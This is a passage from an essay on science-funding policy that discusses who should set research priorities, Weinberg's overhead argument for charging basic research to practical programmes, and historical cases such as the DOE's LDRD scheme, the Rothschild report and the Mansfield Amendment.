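- Citizens need a source of knowledge outside the government, so that they can check what officials tell them.
- Researchers' choice of questions affects which problems reach politicians and which solutions are available. Climate scientists concentrated at first on causes and predictions, and for many years research on how to adapt to a warmer climate got less money.

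She thinks justice itself sometimes requires the research. If a state owes treatment to people with a rare disease, it may also owe them the research needed to develop it.

These interests support different answers to the question of who should choose the projects. Pamuk wants citizens and their representatives to set priorities between fields, since the choice between medicine and oceanography depends on what people value. Within a field, she mostly trusts scientists to judge quality, partly because politicians may cut research to suppress an awkward finding. But to keep established scientists from shutting out new ideas, she would reserve some money for unconventional approaches, put some non-experts on funding committees, or hold a lottery among proposals that pass a quality test.

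This is a strong argument for climate science, epidemiology and toxicology, and it gives people who will never enjoy those subjects a reason to pay for them. It is much weaker for the purest basic research. Ministers do not need to know how the first galaxies formed, and citizens do not need to know it to hold them to account. Pamuk has given another argument from usefulness, with government as the user, and it leaves the telescope in Rawls's second category, along with the opera.

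### What would informed citizens choose?

A vote shows what people want now, but most people know little about the choices. Kitcher proposed a standard that corrects for this, called well-ordered science. Research is well ordered if it follows the priorities that citizens would choose after a long and well-informed discussion.

The review *Science's Social Responsibility* (*Issues in Science and Technology*) and Magnus describe how the imaginary discussion would go. People arrive with their own preferences, learn what others need and what scientists already know, and revise their views out of respect for one another. Someone who eats bananas but has never heard of banana blight might come to see it as a problem worth solving. Once the group agrees on its concerns, impartial experts estimate the chances that research could address each one. A neutral arbitrator turns these estimates into several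 possible research programmes with different budgets, and the citizens vote for one. After the research, they decide how to use the results.

No country could hold this discussion, and critics have objected that it therefore cannot help anyone who has to divide up a real budget. Kitcher replied that they were confusing an ideal with the means of reaching it. Governments need not hold the discussion, he said, and may use any method that leads to the priorities it would have produced. In a later book he suggested one practical method, in which scientists would take small juries of citizens behind the scenes of their research, and the jurors would then explain it to the public and report back on the reaction.

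His reply does not fully meet the objection. In *Well-Ordered Science*, Larroulet Philippi (2018) points out that nobody can know what the ideal discussion would conclude, so nobody can check a real budget against it. A standard does not have to be perfect, but people must be able to apply it. In *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, Keren (2013) doubts that science should be held to this standard at all, and argues that neither Kitcher's reasons nor the usual arguments for democracy support it.

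Magnus takes a more moderate view, which seems right. We cannot use the ideal to set a budget, but we can use it to recognize a bad one. If medical researchers spend heavily on a mild complaint that affects a few people while neglecting a severe disease that affects many, informed citizens would almost certainly object. Such judgments are easier for practical research, where people can compare the harms, than for research that only satisfies curiosity. Teachers know that students' interest in a subject depends on how someone presents it, and even on whether the class is before or after lunch. Given the same facts, the imaginary citizens might therefore choose the telescope after one discussion and a particle accelerator after another.

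### How large a budget, and for which fields?

The intrinsic value of knowledge can justify some public spending, but probably not a budget of the present size. The federal government spent $58.8 billion on basic research in 2024, or about $170 for each person in the United States. The average person probably would not pay that much every year purely to satisfy curiosity. A $100 million telescope costs each American about 30 cents, which is much easier to defend. However, much of the $58.8 billion pays for research related to medicine and other practical work, so curiosity has to justify only the spending that has no other justification.

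Even that part has to compete with other things worth having for their own sake. Harry Johnson, in his essay for the National Academy of Sciences, treated science done for culture as a form of consumption, a way for a rich society to enjoy its wealth, and again asked whether other uses of the money would do more for the society's greatness. If the aim was to make the United States a model for other countries, he thought spending on poverty, race relations or public health might well achieve more. He also insisted that Congress should make that judgment, rather than scientists or any other group that stood to benefit. Johnson was right that defenders of pure science had not shown it was worth more than these alternatives, though he did not show it was worth less. Calling knowledge priceless does not help a legislature decide how much to spend on it.

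The value of knowledge for its own sake is an even poorer guide to dividing money between fields. Claims in soil science must fit the evidence as closely as claims in cosmology, so Weinberg's argument for science over art gives no reason to rank one science above another. Ranking fields by public enthusiasm would put dinosaurs and black holes near the top, but it would partly reward the fields with the best pictures. Jones warns that patrons' taste has been a bad guide in the arts, where Joshua Reynolds painted society portraits and was knighted while William Blake died poor. Scientists also tend to favor their own fields. Weinberg remarked that if you ask high-energy physicists what basic science needs, they will ask for more high-energy physicists, and oceanographers will ask for more oceanography.

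A finance minister choosing between astronomy and soil microbiology could at least justify funding astronomy by saying that many voters want to know about the stars. Hardly any voters are curious about soil bacteria, so a soil microbiologist would do better to tell the minister about crops and antibiotics.

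## What is the overhead argument, and does it hold?

A government that accepts the overhead argument treats basic research as a regular cost of its practical work, much as a company treats its accounts department. The argument is strong for research that a practical programme clearly draws on, such as genetics in medicine. It is much weaker for the purest basic research, such as cosmology, whose cost has to be charged to the country's technology as a whole.

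### The debate in *Minerva*

The argument came out of a debate in *Minerva*, a journal on science and government that the sociologist Edward Shils founded in 1962. In its first volume, Polanyi argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that scientists should choose their own problems and adjust to one another's results, like people working on a jigsaw puzzle together. A few months later, in *Criteria for Scientific Choice*, Weinberg asked how a government should divide its money between whole fields. Scientists can't settle that by adjusting to one another, because even an oceanographer who has chosen a good problem needs someone else to pay for a ship.

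The economist Charles Carter, the journalist John Maddox and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin also wrote about the question in *Minerva*.

American federal spending on research and development grew from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962. While it grew that fast, officials could mostly avoid choosing between projects, but Weinberg thought this could not last. Some well-informed people disagreed that explicit choices were necessary. They pointed out that governments never choose openly between farm subsidies and schools, and that a country that spends so much on smoking and advertising can surely afford a cyclotron. Weinberg answered that if scientists did not choose, the appropriations committees in Congress would do it for them. He added that even with unlimited money, there would not be enough good researchers for every project.

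### Internal and external criteria

Weinberg proposed two kinds of test. Internal criteria concern how well scientists in a field are working, judged by whether the field is ready for rapid progress and whether its people are competent. Only specialists can judge this, but they share the same enthusiasms. Weinberg wrote that on a panel of oceanographers judging oceanography, "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same", so he wanted people from neighbouring fields on every panel.

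External criteria concern why anyone else should pay for the field. He named three:

- Technological merit is the help a field gives to a practical goal that society has already accepted. Engineers who want a breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it burns, need physicists to measure how many neutrons each fuel releases.
- Scientific merit is the light a field throws on neighbouring sciences.
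- Social merit is its bearing on human welfare and values, including health, food, defence, national prestige and cooperation between countries.

Weinberg's definition of scientific merit is unusual because it depends on a field's value to other fields. He took the idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had warned that a branch of mathematics that moves too far from its origins in experience risks becoming "baroque", a mass of detail that interests only its own practitioners. Weinberg extended the warning to all the sciences. He thought the discovery of X-rays was important mostly because it let researchers in many fields see things they could not see before. So researchers in neighbouring fields are better judges of a field's importance than its own members. This is a useful check on self-interest, although it disadvantages a field too new to have many neighbours.

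Weinberg argued that a field had to do well on the three external criteria only if it wanted a lot of money, as "big science" did because it depended on accelerators, ships or rockets. He strongly favoured paying for cheap research that scored zero on all three, as long as competent people were doing it in a field that was ready for progress.

### Molecular biology and high-energy physics

Weinberg then graded five fields and rated molecular biology highest. Biologists were just working out how the genetic code specifies the parts of a protein, and the results mattered to genetics, microbiology and the study of cells. He gave the field an A+ for scientific merit, with very high marks for social merit and probably for medical use. Since the field was not short of money, he suggested paying for many more graduate students and research fellows.

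High-energy physics, the study of subatomic particles with large accelerators, did badly. He agreed that its researchers were the best and had plenty of interesting work to do. But they had set out to explain the force that holds the atomic nucleus together, and had only modestly succeeded. They had instead discovered many strange particles, and other scientists learned little from most of those discoveries. He called the field's direct bearing on technology and human welfare "essentially nil". None of this would have bothered him if the work had been cheap, but it was expensive and occupied brilliant people who could have done more for other sciences. He would have raised its grade for social merit if East and West had built the next great accelerator together, because the expense would then have counted in its favor.

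Weinberg (1964) repeated the argument in *Physics Today*, and Victor Weisskopf, the physicist who then ran CERN, objected. The two men debated it in the magazine that June, in *Two Open Letters*. Weisskopf accepted the three external criteria and said he would go along with the definition of scientific merit, but he could not accept the verdict Weinberg reached by applying them to high-energy physics.

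In 1965 Weisskopf distinguished between "intensive" research, which looks for fundamental laws, and "extensive" research, which explains phenomena using known laws. He put high-energy physics in the intensive group. The physicist Philip Anderson replied in *More Is Different* (1972) that knowing the laws of particles does not let anyone work out how a crystal or a cell behaves. Weisskopf and Weinberg partly meant different things by "fundamental". The laws of particles are fundamental in that everything obeys them, but Weinberg cared about how much other scientists could do with a result, and a chemist can work for a whole career without needing to know about strange particles.

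Weinberg's own field shows how easily such grading can go wrong. He ran a nuclear laboratory and admitted that he was "not unbiased" when he gave nuclear energy high marks. He expected that with a tenth of the effort going into manned space flight, reactors could tap a practically unlimited supply of energy within 10 or 15 years. Breeder reactors still supply hardly any of the world's electricity. He had misjudged whether the technology was ready, which is the kind of internal question he thought experts should answer.

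### The three steps of the argument

In his second *Minerva* article, in 1964, Weinberg asked how much a country should spend on science altogether. He decided this was a bad question because the reasons for funding applied science are so different from the reasons for funding pure science. So he split the total into three parts and charged each to something different.

**Applied research is part of the cost of the practical goal.** Weinberg's example was a programme with $200 million a year to slow population growth in India. It could spend the money on research into better contraceptives or on buying and handing out existing ones, and the officials in charge have to decide which would do more good. The research competes with distribution for money, not with research on the genetic code, which has a different purpose. Weinberg wanted non-scientists to help make such decisions, since scientists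 tend to favour science.

**Mission-related basic research is a fixed charge on the applied research it helps.** Weinberg had seen this work in laboratories. He said that every good applied laboratory sets aside part of its money for basic research, and that the share is usually highest in the laboratories most successful at their practical task. He proposed the same arrangement for a whole country. The National Academy of Sciences' 1965 report to Congress argued that a desalination programme, for example, should pay for basic research on seawater if that would help more than another pilot plant.

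The evidence from laboratories doesn't establish that basic research made them successful, because success may also have given them more money to spend on basic research.

**The purest basic research is an overhead charge on the whole technical enterprise.** No agency can say that it needs cosmology, but Weinberg expected such research to help technology eventually, usually indirectly. A discovery in cosmology might sometimes help directly by explaining something about the atomic nucleus, but more often the help would come through people. For example, a professor who works on an obscure branch of mathematics may inspire a young engineer with the beauty of a more useful one.

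He found official support for this division in an order President Eisenhower signed in 1954. It made the National Science Foundation increasingly responsible for "general-purpose basic research", while other agencies were to continue with basic research close to their own missions. If the Foundation paid for all the purest research, Congress would set the charge each year by approving the Foundation's budget.

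Part of the appeal was political, because taking applied science out of the "science budget" reduced it from about $16 billion to perhaps $1 billion, which was much easier to defend. By 1965, Weinberg regarded the expectation of practical benefits as a firmer basis for public support of pure science than its cultural value, though he did not offer the overhead argument as the noblest reason to support it.

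### A worked example

Suppose a country has two practical programmes. Health spends 1,000 and puts 10% of it into applied research. Energy spends 500 and puts 20% of it into applied research. On top of these budgets, parliament funds basic research equal to 30% of the applied research spending in health and 10% of that in energy. It then adds 5% of all this research spending, applied and basic, for the purest basic research.

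| | Health | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical budget | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Applied research, within that budget | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Mission-related basic research, on top | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Purest basic research, on top | – | – | 12 |

The purest research gets 5% of 240, which is 12. The country spends 1,552 in total, including 252 on research. Weinberg's "technical enterprise" would also include engineering work that the example leaves out, so in practice a lower rate could raise the same amount.

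Suppose oil becomes cheap and parliament halves the energy budget to 250. Applied energy research falls to 50, and the basic research that goes with it falls to 5. All research except the purest now totals 185, and 5% of that is 9.25. The cosmologists lose 23% of their money, although their work is as good as it was the year before.

### Who sets the rate?

The 5% rate does not follow from the argument. In the example, the purest research would get 4.8 at a rate of 2% and 24 at 10%. A minister could defend any of these rates by saying that pure science eventually helps technology. Weinberg accepted this and called the rate a political decision.

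Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist who wrote one of the 15 essays in the National Academy of Sciences report, thought that the right amount of basic research, like that of any overhead, can't be calculated precisely. Too little funding would visibly hurt education and applied research, and too much would lead scientists to waste money, but the range in between is very wide. He proposed starting with the historical figure, 9% of spending on applied research and development, and adjusting it from time to time. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist, suggested that government agencies might often spend 10% to 15% as much on basic research as on applied work.

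Harry Johnson objected to such percentages in the same volume. He wrote that they usually come from some past year, and that there is no reason to think the level was right then or that the right level stays the same.

Johnson's objection is a good one, but it does not apply equally to all basic research. A company that cuts its accounts department too far can find out within months, when bills go unpaid. A health ministry that cuts genetics too far might notice because doctors and drug developers keep running into questions that nobody can answer, and it can then raise the rate. A country that cuts cosmology too far may notice nothing for decades, and even then nobody could trace the loss to the cut. So the rate for mission-related research can improve with experience, while the rate for the purest research remains close to a guess. The guess matters less if the sum is small. In the example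 it is 12 out of 252, but a single large accelerator could change that.

Brooks and the Harvard chemist George Kistiakowsky also proposed that federal money for "little science", the work of individual researchers and small groups, should grow by 15% a year. Kistiakowsky put the cost of little science in 1963 at about $600 million. Brooks arrived at 13% to 15% by forecasting the number of graduate students and university teachers and allowing for the rising cost of each researcher. He considered the forecast conservative.

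Brooks's forecast would be hard to combine with a fixed overhead, because the forecast follows the number of students and an overhead follows the size of the practical work. Suppose basic research starts at 9% of applied spending and grows by 15% a year, while applied spending grows by 3%. After ten years, basic research will have reached 27% of applied spending. A government that promises both the forecast growth and a fixed overhead will sooner or later have to break one of those promises.

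### How should the money be divided between fields?

A minister with a fixed budget for the purest research still has to choose between cosmology and particle physics. In Weinberg's scheme, the overhead determines the size of each budget, and officials use his criteria to divide it. A health agency would give the most weight to medical relevance, while the National Science Foundation would give relatively little weight to technological merit.

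One difficulty is that Weinberg and Weisskopf accepted the same criteria and still disagreed about the grade. Another is that the criteria have no weights. Molecular biology did well on nearly all of them, so it would rank near the top under any weighting. Other fields had mixed grades. High-energy physicists had the talent and knew what to do next, but their results had little bearing on human life. Psychologists, sociologists and economists studied things that matter to everyone, but Weinberg was not convinced that they knew how to attack their most important problems. Without weights for relevance and readiness, the criteria can't settle which group should get the next million dollars.

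Hellström and Jacob (2012), in *Revisiting 'Weinberg's Choice'*, regard many of Weinberg's points as still relevant, but they single out the assumptions behind his three kinds of merit for discussion, and also examine the tension between choosing fields and choosing institutions. Weinberg had put aside whether universities, government laboratories or companies should do the work. But an overhead passes through institutions, so a field that a rich agency has adopted will do better than an equally good field with a poor sponsor or none.

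Kaysen offered a way to divide the money for little science without judging the merit of each field. He thought that the real limit on useful research was the supply of able people, so he suggested that money should follow them. His formula, in the National Academy of Sciences report, was

share of a field = b × Nᵃ × M¹⁻ᵃ

where N is the field's share of all scientists doing basic research, M is its share of new doctorates, and b reflects what it costs to keep a scientist at work in that field. The government chooses *a*, a number between 0 and 1. A high value favours fields that are already large, and a low value favours fields that are attracting young people.

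Suppose chemistry and biology have equal costs, but chemistry has 60% of the scientists and 40% of the new doctorates, and biology has the rest. If *a* is 0.5, the two fields get equal amounts. If *a* is 0.8, chemistry gets about 56% and biology about 44%. Kaysen tested versions of the formula on federal spending in eight fields in 1960 and 1962 and found that the government seemed to have given large fields more than their size justified.

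A formula that funds fields according to their number of new doctorates is simple and hard for a lobby to manipulate in any one year. But students often go where the grants are, so a field that received too much money ten years ago will have trained more people and will now qualify for more money. The formula also doesn't measure whether anyone outside the field benefits, and that benefit was the reason for charging the cost to practical work.

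Kaysen did not propose the formula for big science, where building 56% of an accelerator would not produce a working machine. Brooks pointed out that decisions about such machines are also very hard to reverse, so he wanted scientists and the public to debate them openly. To judge such projects, Kistiakowsky revised Weinberg's criteria and added the number of qualified scientists committed to the work.

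### When practical budgets fall

The most obvious objection to tying science funding to practical budgets is that it can fall when they do, as it does from 12 to 9.25 in the worked example. Training a physicist or building a telescope takes years, and parliament can change energy spending much faster than that.

Weinberg himself saw the danger of tying a science's funding to the budgets of the agencies that support it. In his essay for the National Academy of Sciences, he noted that physics had grown largely on money from the Atomic Energy Commission, the Defense Department and the space agency, whose budgets were no longer rising much. The National Institutes of Health could expect to keep growing. Biology would therefore prosper, while the physical sciences faced a crisis unrelated to the quality of their ideas.

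A country that permanently does less research and engineering will probably find fewer uses for a new theory, so it makes sense for it to spend somewhat less on finding one. But the uses of the purest research lie decades ahead, and this year's energy budget is a poor guide to how much technology the country will have by then. A charge based on how much practical work the country expects to do over a long period would be easier to defend.

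A government could partly achieve this by basing the 5% on average spending over the previous five years. In the example, spending on the purest research would then fall from 12 by 0.55 a year, reaching 9.25 in the fifth year. Laboratories could adjust by not replacing people who retire.

Kaysen recommended temporarily raising the rate when practical budgets decline, then gradually returning it to normal. Parliament would have to raise the charge from 5% to about 6.5% to keep funding for the purest research at 12 after the energy cut.

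Brooks and Kistiakowsky wanted the National Science Foundation to act as a "balance wheel", keeping university research steady by spending more when other agencies spent less. In Weinberg's example, the space agency might fund the study of distant stars at only a third of the level that astronomers thought right, because the stars were not very important to its missions. The Foundation could then provide more money if it judged the work worthwhile as science.

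The Foundation was too small to do this. Kaysen estimated that it provided about 10% of federal support for basic research and thought that its share might rise to as much as a third. Weinberg wanted it to become a billion-dollar agency by about 1970. Brooks thought that its budget might have to grow by 30% a year or more, unless the other agencies openly accepted that training graduate students was part of their job.

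These are sensible ways to run a budget, but they weaken the connection Weinberg was trying to make. If the Foundation gets more money whenever the practical agencies get less, practical spending no longer determines how much basic research the country does. Congress then has to decide what the research is worth in itself or may be worth later, a decision the overhead was supposed to make easier.

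### Does the purest research pay for itself?

Calling cosmology an overhead does not show that engineers need it. A company clearly needs an accounts department, but it is far less obvious that engineers need cosmology. Someone who doubts that the purest research helps technology will also doubt that technology budgets should pay for it.

Weinberg had given such doubters some help in 1963, when he wrote that "technological bolts from the scientific blue" are the exception, and that people overrate the strategy of waiting for one field to solve another's problems by accident. A year later he argued that technology as a whole should pay for research because of benefits that would be mostly indirect. The two views are compatible, since an engineer with a particular problem should not wait for a particle physicist to solve it, but a country may still gain something from having particle physicists.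 That gain would have to justify the price, and Weinberg had said that the price of high-energy physics was terrible and its direct value to technology almost nothing.

The worked example gives a rough idea of the gain needed. If the benefits came at once, the 12 spent on the purest research would pay for itself by making the 240 spent on other research 5% more productive. Usually the benefits take much longer. Kaysen noted that more than 50 years passed between the first systematic study of electric discharges in gases and their practical use in lighting. If a government discounts future benefits by 4% a year, a benefit that arrives in 50 years has to be worth about 85 to justify spending 12 today. Some discoveries have surely returned that much relative to their funding, but the average across all projects, including those that lead nowhere, has to be that high.

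The best reply is that much of the benefit comes sooner, through people. In the National Academy of Sciences report, Brooks described basic science as a net exporter of people to applied science and technology. John von Neumann, a pure mathematician, formulated one of the main ideas behind the design of computers. Enrico Fermi, a pure physicist, played a leading part in putting the nuclear chain reaction to use. Less famous people also learn advanced methods while doing basic research and then take jobs in industry or government. On this account, a country can benefit from funding basic research even when the research itself has no application.

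But people who go into basic research are then unavailable for other work. The physicist Edward Teller complained that American universities sent their best students into basic science and their "not-quite best" into applied science, and Weinberg said that his own experience supported this. Weinberg also worried about medicine, where the proportion of first-year American students with A grades fell from 40% to 13.4% between 1950 and 1960. He believed, though he could not easily document it, that this was partly because the government offered fellowships to students who went into biological research but, with few exceptions, not to future doctors. If he was right, basic research was taking talent from the work it was supposed to benefit.

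The need to train students is also no special reason to fund the purest subjects. A student can learn difficult mathematics by studying blood flow or the strength of alloys, which also have practical uses. A defender of cosmology would have to show that it attracts students the other subjects would miss, or teaches something the others do not. Neither claim is absurd, and many people do first become interested in science because of the stars.

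### Who decides what is relevant?

Weinberg's second step depends on someone deciding which basic research is relevant to which practical programme. Weinberg wanted to interpret relevance broadly. In biology, he counted even the most obscure work on the genes of *E. coli*, a gut bacterium, as relevant to human genetic disorders. In another article he recommended treating all of biomedical science as applied science "as a matter of tactics", because fighting disease would give biologists a stronger claim on public money than enlarging the human spirit would.

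He also had good scientific reasons. Bacteria, mice and people seem to use the same genetic code and build their proteins from the same 20 or so amino acids, so a discovery about one is likely to apply to the others. But if the label is partly a tactic, other scientists can use it too. A particle physicist could call her work relevant to nuclear energy, and an official who is not a physicist would find it hard to dispute that.

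Labels can also go out of date. Weinberg noted that a laboratory may begin a study because it could solve a practical problem, and that ten years later its scientists may still be working on it because they find it interesting, although the budget still lists it as applied science.

University chemistry shows how blurred the categories already were in the 1960s. The National Academy of Sciences reported that the National Science Foundation supplied only 23% of the federal money for basic research in chemistry departments. Most of the rest came from agencies with practical missions. A chemist might have grants from both the Foundation and one of those agencies for similar, often overlapping projects.

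Brooks and Kistiakowsky concluded that agencies should keep supporting university science without reassessing its relevance, because the uses of basic research are hard to predict and the existing system worked. Weinberg instead proposed that when a panel of scientists asked for a major new expense, it should name the practical work the research would support and say what fraction of the agency's budget for that mission the research would use.

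His inventory would be worth having even if many of the entries were wrong, because a panel that has to name a user gives that user a chance to disagree. The judgement also does not have to be exact. If the health agency wrongly turns down a project, the researchers can still apply to the National Science Foundation, which does not require a practical use.

An agency's incentives depend a good deal on whether the charge comes out of its own budget. In the worked example, parliament adds the 30 for basic medical research on top of the health budget, so the health minister loses nothing by calling a doubtful project relevant. If the 30 came out of her 1,000, she would have to give up some hospital beds, and she would look harder at the claim. But she would also be tempted to cut research whose benefits would come after she had left office. It is difficult for a government both to protect long-term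 research by ring-fencing the money and to encourage careful judgement by making the minister pay.

### Toulmin's third possibility

In 1966 Toulmin returned to the question in *Minerva* and asked in his title whether pure science should count as culture, as an overhead or as "tertiary industry". Economists use "tertiary industry" to mean services such as teaching, medicine and entertainment, which grow as a country gets richer because farms and factories need a smaller share of the workforce.

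If research is a service of this kind, the government can fund cosmology without claiming that it will lead to better engines. A rich country doesn't need all its people and money to make things, so it can use some of them for research. The size of the practical programmes and the rate of the overhead charge would then no longer matter.

But a country could also employ the spare people as nurses, teachers or builders, so it still needs a reason to choose research. Weinberg answered a similar claim in 1963, when some people argued that a country with idle steel mills and unemployed workers could not claim it was unable to afford a big cyclotron. He replied that the steel could also go into a large housing programme, and that most voters would probably rather have good houses than good science.

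## What happened when basic research was charged to practical programmes?

Charges on practical programmes to fund basic research lasted longest where the people paying could not easily refuse. Weinberg based part of his overhead argument on laboratories that set aside some of their practical budget for basic research. The US government has since written that practice into law for its energy and weapons laboratories, including his own at Oak Ridge. In 1969, by contrast, the US Congress told the armed forces to stop paying for research they could not tie to a military use. Britain tried a surcharge on government research contracts in the 1970s. Until 1984, a charge on telephone companies partly funded Bell Laboratories, which was privately owned.

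### Laboratory Directed Research and Development

An agency that orders $1 million of work from Sandia National Laboratories, one of three American nuclear weapons laboratories, pays about another $55,000 for research that Sandia chooses. Seventeen Department of Energy laboratories run this scheme, called Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD). They collect the money through their indirect costs, so the research is "overhead" in both senses.

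Congress limits the rate in two provisions of the U.S. Code. *Laboratory-directed research and development programs* (2025) entitles the weapons laboratories to between 5% and 7% of their national security funding for this purpose, and *Funding for laboratory directed research and development* (2025) sets a general ceiling of 6%. The weapons laboratories satisfy both by staying between 5% and 6%.

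The charge raised $1.01 billion in fiscal year 2025 and paid for 2,648 projects, up from $872 million raised two years earlier, according to the Department of Energy (*Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress*, 2026; *Report on Laboratory Directed Research and Development at the DOE National Laboratories*, 2024). The average rate in 2025 was 4.25%, but rates varied a great deal between laboratories.

| Laboratory | Main work | Rate, 2025 | Amount |
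|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Livermore | Nuclear weapons | 5.92% | $177 million |
| Los Alamos | Nuclear weapons | 5.54% | $227 million |
| Sandia | Nuclear weapons | 5.48% | $265 million |
| Oak Ridge | Energy and general science | 3.07% | $65 million |
| Lawrence Berkeley | General science | 2.43% | $29 million |
| Fermilab | Particle physics | 0.74% | $3 million |

The three weapons laboratories raised two-thirds of the money. Laboratories that mainly do basic science charge less, partly because their ordinary programmes already fund that research, as GAO's *National Laboratories* (2001) explains. (GAO is the office that audits the government for Congress.) Directors also have a reason to keep the rate low, since a higher rate makes every other project at the laboratory more expensive. If all 17 laboratories had charged 6% in 2025, they would have raised about $1.4 billion.

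Congress cut the LDRD ceiling from 6% to 4% for fiscal year 2000, and spending at the nine largest participating laboratories fell from $280.6 million to $197.3 million. According to GAO's figures, the weapons laboratories, which had been charging well over 4%, lost 36% of their LDRD money. Idaho's laboratory lost more than half, probably because its main business was environmental clean-up and Congress had also barred the use of clean-up funds for LDRD. The other five had already been charging less than 4%, and their combined spending stayed at about $60 million. Congress restored the 6% ceiling a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy Research and Development Budget for FY2001*.

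Scientists propose projects, panels of colleagues and managers rank them, and the laboratory director decides. The department then checks that each project follows its rules. A project can normally last no more than three years, which is long enough to try an idea but not to build a new field. Much of the money goes to work close to the laboratory's existing plans. Around 2000, Los Alamos spent about two-thirds of its LDRD money on large projects that supported its strategic plan, and GAO found that laboratories generally put the least money into the riskiest research.

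The best evidence of what the money has bought concerns recruitment. Of the postdoctoral researchers Sandia hired between 1996 and 1999, 62% worked on LDRD projects. Livermore later hired 41% of the postdoctoral researchers it had supported through LDRD between 1993 and 1998. According to GAO's *Federal Research* (2004), managers at the weapons laboratories called the scheme vital for attracting scientists, while managers at the science laboratories called it important but less vital. This fits Weinberg's idea that basic research helps practical work by bringing in people, but nobody knows how many of these recruits would have come without the scheme.

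Some projects funded from overhead also contributed to famous discoveries. The Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee's *Subcommittee on LDRD Review Final Report to the Committee* (2017), a review for the Department of Energy, credits a 2008 project at Berkeley with early work by Jennifer Doudna that led to CRISPR gene editing. Another Berkeley project helped Saul Perlmutter move towards the research on the expanding universe that won him a share of a Nobel Prize. An energy laboratory's overhead thus helped to pay for cosmology, Weinberg's own example of the purest basic research. Still, two successes chosen afterwards from thousands of projects are weak evidence about the average project, and Doudna also had long-term support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity.

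The same review reported that LDRD contributed to about a quarter of Livermore's journal articles, and that these were cited more than the rest. The comparison did not adjust for differences between fields. Directors also pick the most promising proposals for LDRD, so the articles might have done well with any source of funding.

Official reviewers have been happier with how the laboratories run the scheme than with how they measure its results. In 2001 GAO examined 25 randomly chosen projects at five laboratories and found that all of them met the department's guidelines. But some laboratories reported five performance measures and others more than a dozen, so Congress could not easily judge the scheme's overall value. In 2017 the advisory committee's reviewers recommended keeping the rate at least as high as it was, and thought an increase might be justified. They also found that the laboratories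 still had no consistent way to track what became of their projects.

The 2017 review also found that large federal programmes had once paid the laboratories directly to keep up their basic skills. Much of that money had disappeared or gone to shorter-term work, and the laboratories were using LDRD to fill the gap. This makes the benefit of the charge harder to judge, because to that extent it has replaced older support for long-term research rather than adding to it.

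Those who pay for LDRD want it to be relevant to their work, and Congress has helped them ask for this. About 17% of the work in the 2025 cost base was for customers outside the Energy Department, such as the Defense Department. Since 2002 Congress has wanted the Energy Secretary to affirm every year that LDRD paid for by other agencies benefits their programmes. The law that created the Department of Homeland Security went further and barred the use of the new department's money for LDRD that does not support its missions.

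These demands have not been hard to meet. The laboratories sorted their customers into defence, non-defence and homeland security, and concluded that each group had received relevant research worth at least what it paid. This test is easy to pass because a single project can be relevant to all three groups. Officials at six agencies also told GAO in 2004 that the charge did not stop them from obeying the limits on their own budgets.

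### The Rothschild report

Britain's version began with Victor Rothschild, a zoologist who had run research at Shell before he took charge of the Cabinet's policy staff. In 1971 he proposed that government departments should buy applied research as customers, specifying what they wanted and paying a laboratory or research council to do the work as contractor. To fund this, he wanted to move part of the medical, agricultural and environmental research councils' budgets to the departments that used their results.

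His plan looks a lot like Weinberg's division. Departments would pay for applied research out of their practical budgets, plus a 10% surcharge for more basic work by the contractor. A £100,000 contract for research on cattle disease would therefore bring the laboratory another £10,000. A supporter pointed out in the House of Lords in February 1972 that about 75% of the science budget would stay outside the departments' direct control (Hansard, *Government Research and Development*).

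The surcharge was tied to practical spending, so it would shrink whenever a department cut its contracts. It is also unclear how consistently departments paid the recommended 10%, so laboratories may not have received the full amount.

Scientists objected most strongly to Rothschild's proposal to give the health department a quarter of the Medical Research Council's funds. The Spectator (1971) welcomed the customer principle but argued that the transfer went too far, because it would cut into research that nobody could carry out on request. It also cited Harold Himsworth, the Council's former head, who had complained that the initiative in clinical research would pass to government departments.

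The government adopted the principle in 1972, with smaller transfers than Rothschild had proposed. By March 1977 peers were worried about how it was working. According to Hansard (1977), one warned that a system with many customers might produce too many small projects, crowding out good large ones, and asked whether every department that needed a chief scientist had one.

The medical part of the scheme lasted less than a decade. By 1981 the health departments had returned the money to the Medical Research Council and stopped commissioning biomedical research from it. The historical study *Rothschild reversed* calls this the most notable departure from the system. The usual explanation is that the health departments were poor customers. An official may know that too many people die of strokes without knowing whether to order research on blood clotting, brain cells or ambulance services. The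 departments therefore relied on the Council's scientists to tell them what to commission, and the contracts added paperwork to decisions the Council would have made anyway.

That explanation is plausible, but medicine also had powerful defenders, and their influence may have mattered as much as the quality of the commissioning. The government kept the principle elsewhere and restated its support in 1979 and 1993. Agricultural research had no strong defender. When the agriculture ministry commissioned less work in the 1980s, the agricultural research council closed institutes and shed staff.

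### The Mansfield Amendment

After the Second World War, the American armed forces paid for a great deal of university science that was only loosely connected to weapons. This worked like an overhead charge, though nobody called it that, because part of a large practical budget went to general research.

Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, thought universities had come to depend too much on the military. According to figures he quoted in Physics Today, the Defense Department planned to spend $311 million in fiscal year 1970 on basic research of the kind universities do, compared with $277 million from the National Science Foundation. Defence officials replied that much of this research was relevant to current or possible military needs.

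His amendment, section 203 of that year's defence authorisation act, limited the department's research money to projects with a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (1970) reviewed, at his request, how the department was applying the amendment.

The direct cuts were small. By the usual count, the department found that only a few per cent of its projects, worth roughly $9 million, failed the test. But officials were more cautious than the law required. Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970) reported that they also applied the test to projects running on money left over from earlier years. In April the House Armed Services Committee complained that a provision that had seemed harmless was now damaging research, and in May the House voted to drop it for the following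 year. After one year, Congress replaced the strict rule with a much weaker test, under which a project needed only a potential military relationship in the opinion of the Defense Secretary.

Mansfield wanted civilian agencies to take over the research, but his amendment did not transfer any money to them, so the National Science Foundation had to get its own funds from Congress. It did take over some large commitments. The best known is a group of university materials research laboratories, which it took over in 1972 from ARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency.

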